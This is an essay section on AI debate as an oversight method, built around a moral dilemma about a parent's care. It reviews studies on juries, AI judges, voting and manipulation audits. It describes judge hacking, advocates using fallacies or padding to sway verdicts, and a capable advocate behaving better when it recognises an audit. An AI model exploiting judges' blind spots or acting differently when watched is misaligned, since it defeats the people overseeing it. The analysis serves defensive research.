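The trained critics used bold type, capital letters and phrases such as "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Designers can safely ban these, since they give the judge no information about the solution. But the critics used them to describe an opponent's argument, so this is weak evidence for a rule against describing how a decision would feel to the people it affects.

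There is a good case for such a rule anyway. The daughter may decide out of guilt before she has asked whether she deserves to feel guilty. An opponent will also struggle to refute a harrowing scene that makes no definite claim. The opponent may have to respond with a scene of its own, and the outcome of the debate then depends on which scene is more upsetting.

But feelings can also draw attention to facts that matter. For example, a description of her father's panic can make the daughter realise how frightened he would be. The personal narratives of people who had escaped slavery worked partly in this way, by making readers feel the reality of slavery, which its defenders had described as a matter of property.

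A rule against emotional appeals would also favour some moral theories over others. Someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing, or who argues from a general principle about promises, can make most of their case without them. Care ethics would lose more, because it emphasises particular relationships and noticing what another person needs. So would the view, associated with David Hume, that moral judgements rest on sentiment. Allowing every appeal isn't neutral either, because it favours the side whose harms are easier to picture, and a father weeping is easier to picture than a daughter slowly becoming exhausted.

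As a compromise, organisers could allow a story if it is accurate and the advocate says what it is meant to show. An advocate could describe the father's first night in the care home and add that he would be frightened however kind the nurses were. The opponent could then dispute how likely this fear is or how long it would last. A defender of care ethics might object that spelling out the point loses part of what the story conveys. To meet this objection, organisers could let people who have lived through the decision tell their own stories, separately from the advocates' speeches. No experiment has compared moral debates with and without such a rule, so organisers who adopt one should tell the judge what it excludes.

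## Choosing the judges and combining their verdicts

However strict the rules of a debate are, the person who judges it has beliefs before it begins. Someone who nursed their mother at home for six years will hear the case for the care home differently from a nurse who works in one. The daughter has to decide for herself, but she could ask other people to hear the debate and advise her. She would then have to choose whom to ask and work out what their votes mean if they disagree.

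### What judges believe beforehand

Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against the scientific literature, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They answered once, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single consultant, and answered again. The consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time. The table shows how often the judges were right:

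| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The groups were also almost equally accurate before the debate, so a person's general outlook on the pandemic did little to predict whether they would judge a particular claim correctly.

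The danger of a single adviser is clearest among judges who began with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one. Only 49% of them kept the right answer. Sceptics kept it more often than mainstream judges (61% against 40%), perhaps because they were more used to doubting confident experts.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone states and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, where they heard two advisers, and 0.335 after consultancies, where they heard one. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

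In the first version of the paper, only AI judges assessed a further set of claims, about climate change. The human evidence therefore comes from a single subject, on which scientists had established an answer that both sceptics and believers could move towards. Two people who disagree about how binding a promise is have no such answer.

### Five hundred human judgements

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people had weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each participant first stated a general belief, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The participant then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States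 banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it merely lost interest in researching them.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The participant then chose again. In other conditions, people questioned a single consultant, answered a question about a related subject after the debate, or discussed the debate with others. The researchers collected 507 human judgements in all:

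| Procedure | Right at the start | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three judges after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
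| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Only the improvements from debate alone and from the two kinds of vote were statistically significant. Debate corrected 21% of the judges and misled 4%. Consultancy corrected 20% and misled 23%, yet it raised people's average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% exaggerates debate's advantage over consultancy, because the debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group. In the final figures, debate was ahead by about nine points. Among people who began with the false general belief, the share choosing the true statement rose from 20% to 44% after debate, so most of them were still wrong.

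The researchers detected no benefit from discussion. Groups of two to four people chatted online for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to speak. About 5% of participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and 6% did the reverse. Their average confidence rose from 56 out of 100 before the debate to 71 after the discussion. A longer conversation about a moral question might help more, since one person may raise a consideration nobody else had thought of, but a short one seems likely to make a group more confident without improving its judgment.

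### Why voting helped

Carro and colleagues simulated group votes by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and taking the majority of each group's individual answers. In a weighted version, each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one person at 90 could outvote two at 40. Weighting produced the right answer in 47 groups and simple majorities in 45, a difference too small to base a procedure on.

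Most of the benefit of voting follows from arithmetic that the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

In the experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of individual answers were right after the debates. The formula then gives 63%, close to the 62.5% the researchers found. But by the same formula, majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 45% of the time, a majority of three is right 43% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 16% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* therefore describes crowds as wise only in "suitable circumstances".

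Across the 72 groups, the majority was right after the debate 83% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, and 42% of the time when most had started with the false one. Debate moved both kinds of group towards the truth, but a vote did not reliably correct groups that were mostly mistaken to begin with.

### Judge hacking and juries

These debaters defended statements that the researchers had assigned. An advocate training to win could instead search for claims its judge gets wrong, which would be more dangerous. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debate is vulnerable to this kind of judge hacking whenever the judge makes systematic errors, because the debaters can steer the argument towards those errors. Voudouris proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy.

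A calculation with invented numbers shows why steering matters and how a jury might help. Suppose a judge is reliably wrong about 5% of the claims that could come up. On a claim picked at random, she is right 95% of the time. But if an advocate can choose among 20 claims that would each win the debate, the chance that at least one falls in a blind spot is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With a jury, the advocate needs a claim that most jurors get wrong:

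| Jurors | Chance of a usable claim if blind spots are unrelated | Chance if blind spots are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 14% | 64% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 64% |

Combining verdicts helps only if the jurors' errors do not all point the same way, so diversity matters more than size. Voudouris warns that when jurors share a bias, combining their verdicts can amplify the error instead of correcting it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly distinguishes noise in human answers, which a procedure can overcome by taking enough samples, from systematic error, which it has to withstand in some other way.

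Some of people's moral biases probably meet the condition. A retired nurse on the jury may trust care homes too much, and a man whose mother died in a bad one may trust them too little. An appeal that exploits the first juror's bias will irritate the second. Organisers can find such people by asking about experience instead of opinions. They should include people who chose each option in a similar situation.

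Other biases push almost everyone in the same direction, but organisers can vary the material so that they push different jurors in opposite directions. Choosing expert jurors would not remove the effect of the order of presentation, which influenced even specialists in ethics. Organisers can instead have half the jurors read the case for the care home first and the other half read it second. They can divide different wordings among the jurors in a similar way.

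That method fails when the bias attaches to the content of a position. If almost everyone finds it easier to feel guilty about a helpless parent than worried about a tired daughter, the advocate for the parent has an advantage that an equally skilled opponent can't cancel out, and twelve jurors who share the bias offer little more protection than one. A jury may even make such biases more important, because an advocate who faces many different people gains most from exploiting a weakness they all have. Whole societies have also shared moral errors. A jury of free men in a slave-owning city could have included rich and poor, young and old, and still have been unanimous because of a prejudice they all shared.

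The best available response is to include people less affected by the shared bias, such as jurors from another culture or someone with early dementia who can speak from experience about the father's situation. Nobody has measured how much this reduces the correlation between jurors' moral errors. It isn't clear how anyone could, since that would require knowing which verdicts were wrong.

### Preparing the judges

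Judges in both experiments recorded an opinion before hearing any argument, which let the researchers distinguish judges the debate persuaded from those who had agreed all along. A juror on the daughter's question could write down which option she favours, how sure she is, and what would change her mind. The last is the most useful because she can check her later verdict against it.

Recording an opinion can also make people less willing to change it, since they like to stay consistent with what they have said. The believers in homeopathy who rated the research halfway through an experiment were later influenced by their own ratings. It seems safer for jurors to write down their view once, before the first argument, and keep it from the advocates and each other. With enough jurors, the organisers could ask only half of them to do this and compare the two halves' verdicts.

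Jurors can also write out the reasons for their verdict. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study did so after both debates and consultancies, so the study does not show whether it helped. The experiments on ChatGPT's moral advice found that written reasons are a poor guide to what persuaded someone, but they are useful because other people can respond to them. If a juror writes that the father would be alone all day, when both advocates agreed that he would not, the organisers can point out the mistake before her vote counts.

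Arguing back may matter more than either. In the experiments Tomaino describes, people who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

A juror who thinks this way lets claims pass that she would have challenged in ordinary conversation. Organisers could ask her to write down her best objection to each advocate's case before she reads the other side's reply. She would then be arguing for her own benefit, even if she thinks the AI can't learn from it. No experiment has tested this on moral questions, and it could make her better at defending her initial view. Asking her to object to both cases, including the one she prefers, should reduce that risk.

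A juror who puts her objection directly to an advocate may achieve less than she expects. In a study described by MIT Sloan, Boston Consulting Group employees questioned an AI system's answer to a business problem, and the system defended its original answer more strongly the harder they challenged it. An assigned advocate has even less reason to back down, so a juror should not take its persistence as a sign that her objection was weak.

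### AI systems as judges

AI judges would be cheaper than people and could hear every debate twice, once in each order. They have sometimes done well on factual questions. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the COVID-19 claims while playing characters with the same backgrounds and beliefs as the human participants. It was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew its character, compared with 70.1% for the participants. But it gave the same verdict as the person it was playing only 66% of the time, so a simulation of someone's daughter would be a poor substitute for her.

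In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI judges gained much less from debate than people did. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse (85.3% to 78.9%, not quite significant), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of these judges already had the facts, so a debate could add little. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate made it more likely to choose the matching false statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with debate, but only from 4% to 20% correct. Newer models may judge better, but the differences between these models are a reason not to trust an untested AI judge.

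**Panels of AI judges.** A panel helps little if its members make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation *ρ* between the errors of judges built from a single model. For one model, Qwen3, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one set of questions. As a rough guide, *n* judges with correlated errors are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.95, seven judges are worth 1.04. Mixing models from different companies did not make the errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same. In 82 of 83 cases where one AI judge was confidently wrong, the middle verdict of three others was the same wrong answer.

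Discussion can make a panel of identical judges worse. Carro and colleagues let three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate after each had given a verdict. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. In panels with no need for consensus, lone judges changed their answer more often when they were right (26% of the time) than when they were wrong (18%).

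In mixed panels, different models played people of different backgrounds. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, but did not help uniform ones. The researchers varied the models and the characters together, so either could have caused the improvement. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

**Moral verdicts.** There is less reason to trust AI judges when there is no answer to test them against. Research on moral competence has shown that rewording a dilemma can change a model's choice almost completely. Even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on non-moral tasks when the two answers swapped places.

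AI judges may also give way too easily to skilled advocates. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* describes a simulated legal contest by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, who used evidence from real court cases. Suttle concluded that the arguments put to the AI models substantially shaped their legal conclusions. He pointed out that a judge should be open to argument but should decide on the law and the facts, not the advocate's skill. In a moral debate, there is no statute to constrain the judge's decision.

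Models' moral views seem to shift in a consistent direction when they talk to one another. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on dilemmas about harming one person directly to benefit others. All six found the harm more acceptable when they discussed it in twos or threes than when they judged alone. Human groups also shift this way, apparently because they pay more attention to the outcome, whereas the AI groups became less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between people. If a panel of AI judges concluded after discussion that the daughter may break her promise, that verdict could partly reflect the discussion format rather than her father's situation.

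AI systems are better suited to work that a person can check, such as listing the objections an advocate never answered or alerting a juror when her written reasons rely on a figure both sides rejected. They should not vote on moral questions such as how much loyalty should count.

### What a moral vote means

The case for juries assumes that the questions jurors decide have correct answers. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on human judgement, lists pooling judges, weighting them by confidence and letting them talk before rating as open questions. It specifies that the outputs they rate have a quality that is knowable in theory. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement and "plural and contested values" as two separate obstacles to supervising AI. A jury is a remedy for biased judgement, but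 if two jurors weigh loyalty differently after careful thought, neither has necessarily made an error that the other could correct.

Suppose twelve jurors hear the daughter's debate, and eight say she may break her promise. If there is a moral truth, and each juror independently finds it with probability *p*, a vote of *a* to *b* multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*a* − *b*).

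If *p*, each juror's chance of being right, is 60%, the vote of eight to four multiplies the odds that the majority's answer is right by about five. If *p* is 40%, because the jurors share a bias, the vote divides those odds by about five. The researchers could estimate *p* for the scientific claims by counting how often people were right. Nobody can do that for promises, so we can't tell whether the same vote is evidence for the majority's answer or against it.

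A vote can still settle what to do. A society that has to divide its computing power between two populations of digital minds must act on some answer, and a majority vote gives each citizen an equal say. The losing side can accept the result as fair and still believe it is wrong. But a vote of this kind is a way of sharing power, so the voters should be the people bound by the decision or their representatives. The daughter doesn't need a majority to act, and her jurors won't have to live with the result.

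Confident judges' votes should not count for more on these questions. Confidence did track accuracy in the scientific debates, where judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But confidence about a promise may reflect only strength of feeling, and weighting votes by it would give the most influence to the least flexible judges.

**Voting on the parts.** Organisers can get more from the jurors by asking about each part of the question separately, though the answers may not add up. Imagine three jurors who all think that the daughter may break her promise only if her father would be better cared for in the home, and only if better care is enough to release her:

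| Juror | Better care in the home? | Enough to release her? | May she break the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, although each juror is consistent. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Whoever chooses whether to count votes on the premises or on the conclusion can therefore decide the result. Publishing the whole table avoids that choice and shows the daughter that the second juror objects on principle, while the third only needs better evidence about the home.

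Naming a single winner makes sense when the question is factual and the jurors have some record of getting such questions right, or when a group has to act together. Otherwise the organisers should report how the jurors divided and why. A useful report on the daughter's debate might read: "Before the debate, the jurors were split six to six. Eight now think she may break her promise, and four believe that only her father could release her from it. All twelve think she should visit at least weekly." This shows her what the jurors agreed on after the debate and where she will have to make up her own mind.

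The organisers should also check near-unanimous verdicts. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* distinguishes captured courts and committees that are forced to agree from those that are packed to control the result while dissenters go on the record. In the first case, agreement itself is a sign of capture. If twelve jurors give the same verdict on a question that usually divides people, they might have been persuaded by an excellent argument or just by a compelling story. The organisers could look at whether the jurors give different reasons in their own words or all repeat a phrase from one advocate's closing speech. Packing is harder to detect from the votes, so the organisers should also publish how they chose the jurors.

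Even when the split is reported honestly, people may defer to the majority. If the daughter first learns that eight of twelve jurors approve, she may treat that as a good enough recommendation and stop there. She should read the jurors' reasons and write down her own view before she learns the count.

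## Testing whether the procedure resisted manipulation

If eight of twelve jurors say the daughter may break her promise, they may have weighed the reasons, or they may have sided with whichever advocate spoke last. An *audit* can help show which. The organisers run the debate several times, changing one thing each time, and check whether the verdict changes only when the reasons do.

The daughter can't be the judge in an audit, because she would remember the first version while reading the second. The organisers need other judges, preferably some who have faced a similar decision, and should show each of them only one version. Carro and colleagues did this in their scientific debates so that seeing one debate couldn't affect how a person judged another debate.

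Simulating people with AI would be cheaper than recruiting them, but simulated people may not change their minds as real people do. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compares the two after both read the same balanced briefing. On questions about groups they did not belong to, real people became more moderate, while the people GPT-5.1 simulated became less moderate.

### Swapping the advocates and the order

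The first test is to swap which AI system argues for which side. If a position wins only when a particular system defends it, the judges are probably responding to that system's skill, though the system may also have found a good argument that the other one missed. To check, the organisers can give both systems a list of every argument either has made and run the debate again. If the result no longer depends on which system defends the position, the missing argument was probably the cause. When both advocates are copies of one model, swapping them changes nothing, so the organisers need a second model for this test.

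The second test is to swap the order of the two sides. If the cases are written, the organisers only have to show them in the opposite order. If the advocates reply to each other, the organisers must run the debate again with the other side opening, and should run each order several times because the arguments will also vary a little between runs. A position that gains support just by going first or last is benefiting from something other than its reasons, though not necessarily from a trick by an advocate. For example, the first speaker may have used half its speech to explain the father's illness, which left the second free to argue. Giving every judge the same summary of the facts beforehand would rule out that cause.

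Organisers should run the same question with the advocates in both speaking orders, or they won't know what caused a difference in verdicts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. One AI advocate accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges found the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful advocate spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

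This apparently large advantage for speaking first could be due to differences in difficulty between the stories. There were only four stories, and the order was the same in every debate about a given story. The truthful side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, which may have been harder to solve. An order effect is still plausible, because the first speaker won about 63% of the time in one pair of stories and 59% in the other. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from that of difficulty.

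### An invented audit

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 400 people judge a debate about whether the daughter may break her promise (side A) or may not (side B). The organisers divide them at random into four groups of 100, and each group sees a different combination of order and advocates. The table shows the share who side with A:

| | Model 1 defends A | Model 2 defends A | Average |
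|---|---|---|---|
| A speaks first | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| A speaks second | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Average | 55% | 51% | 53% |

Speaking first is worth 60 − 46 = 14 points to A. Having Model 1 as its advocate is worth 55 − 51 = 4 points. Each of these figures compares one half of the judges with the other half, so its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by luck from one audit to the next, is about

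√(0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.05,

or 5 points. The order effect is 2.8 times its standard error. If order made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in only about one audit in 200. The plausible range for the true effect is wide, from about 4 points to 24.

The effect of swapping models is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The estimate is also too imprecise to show that the two models are equally persuasive, because the true difference could plausibly be anything from 14 points in favour of Model 1 to 6 points in favour of Model 2.

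A's average of 53% across the two speaking orders is not enough to declare it the winner. A has a clear majority when it speaks first and falls short of one when it speaks second, so a coin toss over who speaks first could decide the daughter's debate. Averaging the two orders is fair to both sides, but the judges' verdict without any order effect would be 53% only if speaking first helped A exactly as much as speaking second hurt it, and nobody knows whether it did. Even if we ignore the order effect, 53% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it is compatible with an even split.

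The organisers should therefore report that the judges were closely divided and that the order mattered. They could then change the procedure, for example by having both advocates write each round at the same time, and repeat the audit with new judges.

An audit of this size would miss smaller effects. With *N* judges in total, the standard error is about 1/√*N*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size *d*, the organisers need roughly

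*N* = (2.8/*d*)²

judges. That is 400 for an effect of 14 points and 4,900 for an effect of 4. Running many tests creates the opposite problem. If each of six independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The organisers should decide beforehand which tests they will run and what result would worry them.

### Changing the arguments

For the third test, a neutral writer rewords both cases without changing any of their claims. If support for A changes a good deal, the original wording probably influenced people. The change may also be innocent, because the new version isn't quite equivalent or makes a difficult idea easier to understand. Before the audit, the organisers can ask a separate group of readers to list the claims in each version, then discard any rewording that adds or loses a claim. They should try several rewordings, since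 a verdict unchanged by one could still change with another.

The fourth test removes an advocate's reasons but keeps its recommendation, as Landes and colleagues did with single advisers. Testing one side at a time is best, because if both sides lose their reasons and the verdicts stay the same, the two sets of reasons may have balanced each other. If only A loses its reasons and keeps its support, the judges were probably following the recommendation or their own prior beliefs. They may also have known A's reasons already, since anyone can work out that caring for a sick parent is exhausting. The test is more informative when a case depends on facts the judges could not have known, such as what the father wrote in a letter.

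In the fifth test, the organisers plant a mistake in one side's case. For example, they could have the advocate for the promise switch between two meanings of "abandoning" the father mid-argument. If the flawed case does as well as the sound one, the judges may not be following the argument. Or they may have noticed the flaw but thought the case was strong enough without that step. Asking them to mark any weak passages after they have given their verdict would show whether they noticed it.

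Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on their detective stories by rewriting one side's speeches to add logical fallacies, technical jargon, length or heavy repetition of its opening claims. They rewrote the truthful side's speeches in some debates and the other side's in the rest. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but the study was too small to confirm any of them separately.

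When asked after the verdict, only 30% of judges could say which side had used a technique, and 11% could say which technique it was. Those who identified the side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a technique may protect people from it, or some judges may have just blamed the side they had already rejected.

The experiment is a poor guide to how well an opponent protects the judge, for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent answered the original version and never mentioned the added fallacy. An audit should let the opponent read and answer the flawed case, then compare verdicts with and without that reply to measure how much it protects the judge. Second, the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away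 from it, so a typical attempt at manipulation may be less effective.

Planted flaws are useful because the organisers know where they are. Finding the real errors in a long argument is slow and expensive, as *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out. AI checkers are not yet a good substitute for human readers. In a test described in *EngTrace* (2025), researchers inserted a misstated rule or formula into each of 60 correct engineering solutions. Four AI judges labelled at most about a third of these changes as errors.

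Organisers can also use planted flaws to estimate roughly how many real ones the judges missed. Suppose the organisers plant ten flaws, and the judges find six of them plus three real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the judges have found about 60% of the real ones too, so there are about 3/0.6 = 5 real flaws and the judges missed about two.

That condition probably fails in a way that makes the judges look better than they are. The organisers can plant only flaws they understand, and these tend to be small and self-contained. *Tampered ML* (2026) reports that leading AI models often failed to pick the sounder of two research plans that differed by a single planted flaw. It describes even these results as optimistic, because real plans contain several weaknesses that interact, and there is no sound copy to compare them with. In a moral argument, people may also disagree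 about what counts as a flaw. A judge who thinks promises bind absolutely will see a flaw in any argument that weighs a promise against someone's health.

### Asking again weeks later

For the last test, the organisers ask the judges for their verdicts again after a few weeks. If many have returned to their earlier views without learning anything new, the debate may have moved them through a passing emotion, or they may have forgotten good reasons. To help tell which happened, the organisers can have half of the judges reread the cases before they answer. They also need a comparison group that answers twice without reading a debate, since answers can change anyway. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues found in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) that people who only took the same opinion survey twice tended to disagree less the second time.

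Some fading is normal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The influence of AI did not fade faster than that of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought it might, because AI's long, rapid messages left people less opportunity to object, and some psychologists expect changes of mind to last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments. So how fast an effect fades is weak evidence about how it came about.

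A lasting change in people's views doesn't prove that they changed for good reasons either. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from moral rules and the other from the best overall consequences. Each version made people more inclined towards its way of thinking. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to favour the best consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

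Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effects to mean that people had internalised the arguments instead of just going along with them. That may be right, but it doesn't show that people had found the better reasons. Each version gave people only one side, and both had lasting effects, so by that test both groups would have found the better reasons.

### Comparing debate with human deliberation

All of these tests compare one version of an AI debate with another. Organisers can also compare the debate with a different method of changing people's minds, one they already trust. One candidate is *deliberative polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. It is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if they had the time and resources to consider it properly.

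The organisers of a deliberative poll choose a random, representative sample of citizens and ask for their opinions on an issue. The participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the original questions again. Some polls also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. In the online version that Goyal and colleagues describe, groups usually have 5 to 12 members, and software limits each turn to 45 seconds.

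*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used such polls as a standard for judging the influence of AI. Its 65 policy proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, and included giving every adult $1,000 a month, building new nuclear plants and letting chatbots give offensive answers. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

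Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked to a model and rated them again. Three quarters discussed the topic, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The discussions of the topic lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots.

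Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support when people deliberated also tended to gain support when people talked to an AI system. This was true of both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The control group showed no sign of this pattern, so the discussion itself seems to have caused it.

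Deliberation had reduced the spread of opinions by 0.13 points, while talking to AI was followed by an increase of about 0.1, although the difference from the control group was not quite significant. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, whereas the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a political opponent would.

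The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some much more than others. For example, participants rated GPT-5 well below most of the other models, but it influenced their opinions about as much.

These results are encouraging about ordinary AI conversations, but they do not test advocates, because each participant talked to one model that had no side to defend. To apply the method to the daughter's question, organisers could hold a deliberative poll among people who have cared for a parent and show an AI debate to a similar group. If the debate moved people towards keeping the promise and deliberation moved them away from it, that would be a warning sign of manipulation. But Hewitt and colleagues point out that such a difference could also have an innocent explanation, since the AI systems may have supplied a relevant fact that the human groups lacked.

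Human deliberation is appealing as a standard mainly because people can accept it without agreeing on the answer. Supporters and opponents of a wealth tax may both accept that reading balanced material and talking to people who disagree is a good way to form a view. The method suits moral questions because it doesn't require an agreed set of correct answers.

But deliberation can also change people's minds without giving them good reasons. Goyal and colleagues used an AI system to classify 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups in a poll of students and others at American colleges. When members of a group expressed more support for a proposal, the group's opinions moved further towards it, including those of members who had said nothing about it. This could be conformity, but the link was stronger when speakers justified their views, which Goyal and colleagues take as a sign that people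 selectively adopt well-reasoned arguments. However, their measure of justification counts examples and anecdotes, so a harrowing story about a care home could score well. The study also can't show what caused the changes, because nobody assigned the statements at random.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several further problems. Experts choose what goes into the briefing, and no choice is completely neutral. The idea of deliberation as a source of legitimacy comes from Western liberal democracies, and all their data came from Americans. Polls also go out of date. The effects of deliberation may not last either. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), people who took part in the 2019 poll eventually went back to their old political views.

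Deliberation therefore seems reasonable as a comparison, but not as a standard the AI debate must meet. If an AI debate and a human discussion move people in opposite directions, the organisers should find out why, and either could be at fault. If they move people in the same direction, manipulation specific to AI becomes less likely. Developers should not train models to match the polls. Hewitt and colleagues also warn against this, because a model could produce the same average changes by quite different means.

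### What an audit cannot show

An audit works by comparing versions, so it can't detect a bias that affects every version equally. Suppose that in the invented audit, guilt about a helpless parent lowered support for A by 15 points in all four groups. Without the guilt, the figures would have been 77%, 73%, 63% and 59%. The order effect would still be 14 points and the effect of swapping models 4 points, so the audit would not show that guilt had lowered average support from 68% to 53%.

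As with panels of AI judges, using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that auditors should measure how similarly models behave instead of counting the companies that made them. Auditors can do this for facts about dementia by checking how often both models make the same error, but they have no list of errors to check for the moral part of the daughter's question.

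Human deliberation can expose a bias that the AI systems share, unless people share it too, as with a prejudice common to a whole society.

A changed verdict also doesn't show whether an advocate tried to manipulate anyone, since good reasons can change a verdict too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how well those techniques work. Organisers could do the same by having readers mark threats, flattery and unfounded appeals to guilt in the transcripts. This would catch an advocate whose manipulation failed on these judges but might work on the daughter.

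Passing an audit today is also weak evidence that the procedure would resist more capable advocates. Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use, so their experiment doesn't show what a model would discover if its training rewarded winning. A stronger advocate might find an appeal that works in any order and any wording, which the swaps would miss. It might also recognise that it was being audited and behave better than usual. Planted flaws would become less informative too, because the organisers can't plant a flaw too subtle for them to understand.

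Replacing one model with another may also become less useful as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Organisers should at least repeat the audit whenever they change the models, and include debates in which one advocate is instructed to win by any means. If those instructions move the verdicts much further than ordinary instructions do, the judges are vulnerable to an advocate that learns the same methods on its own.
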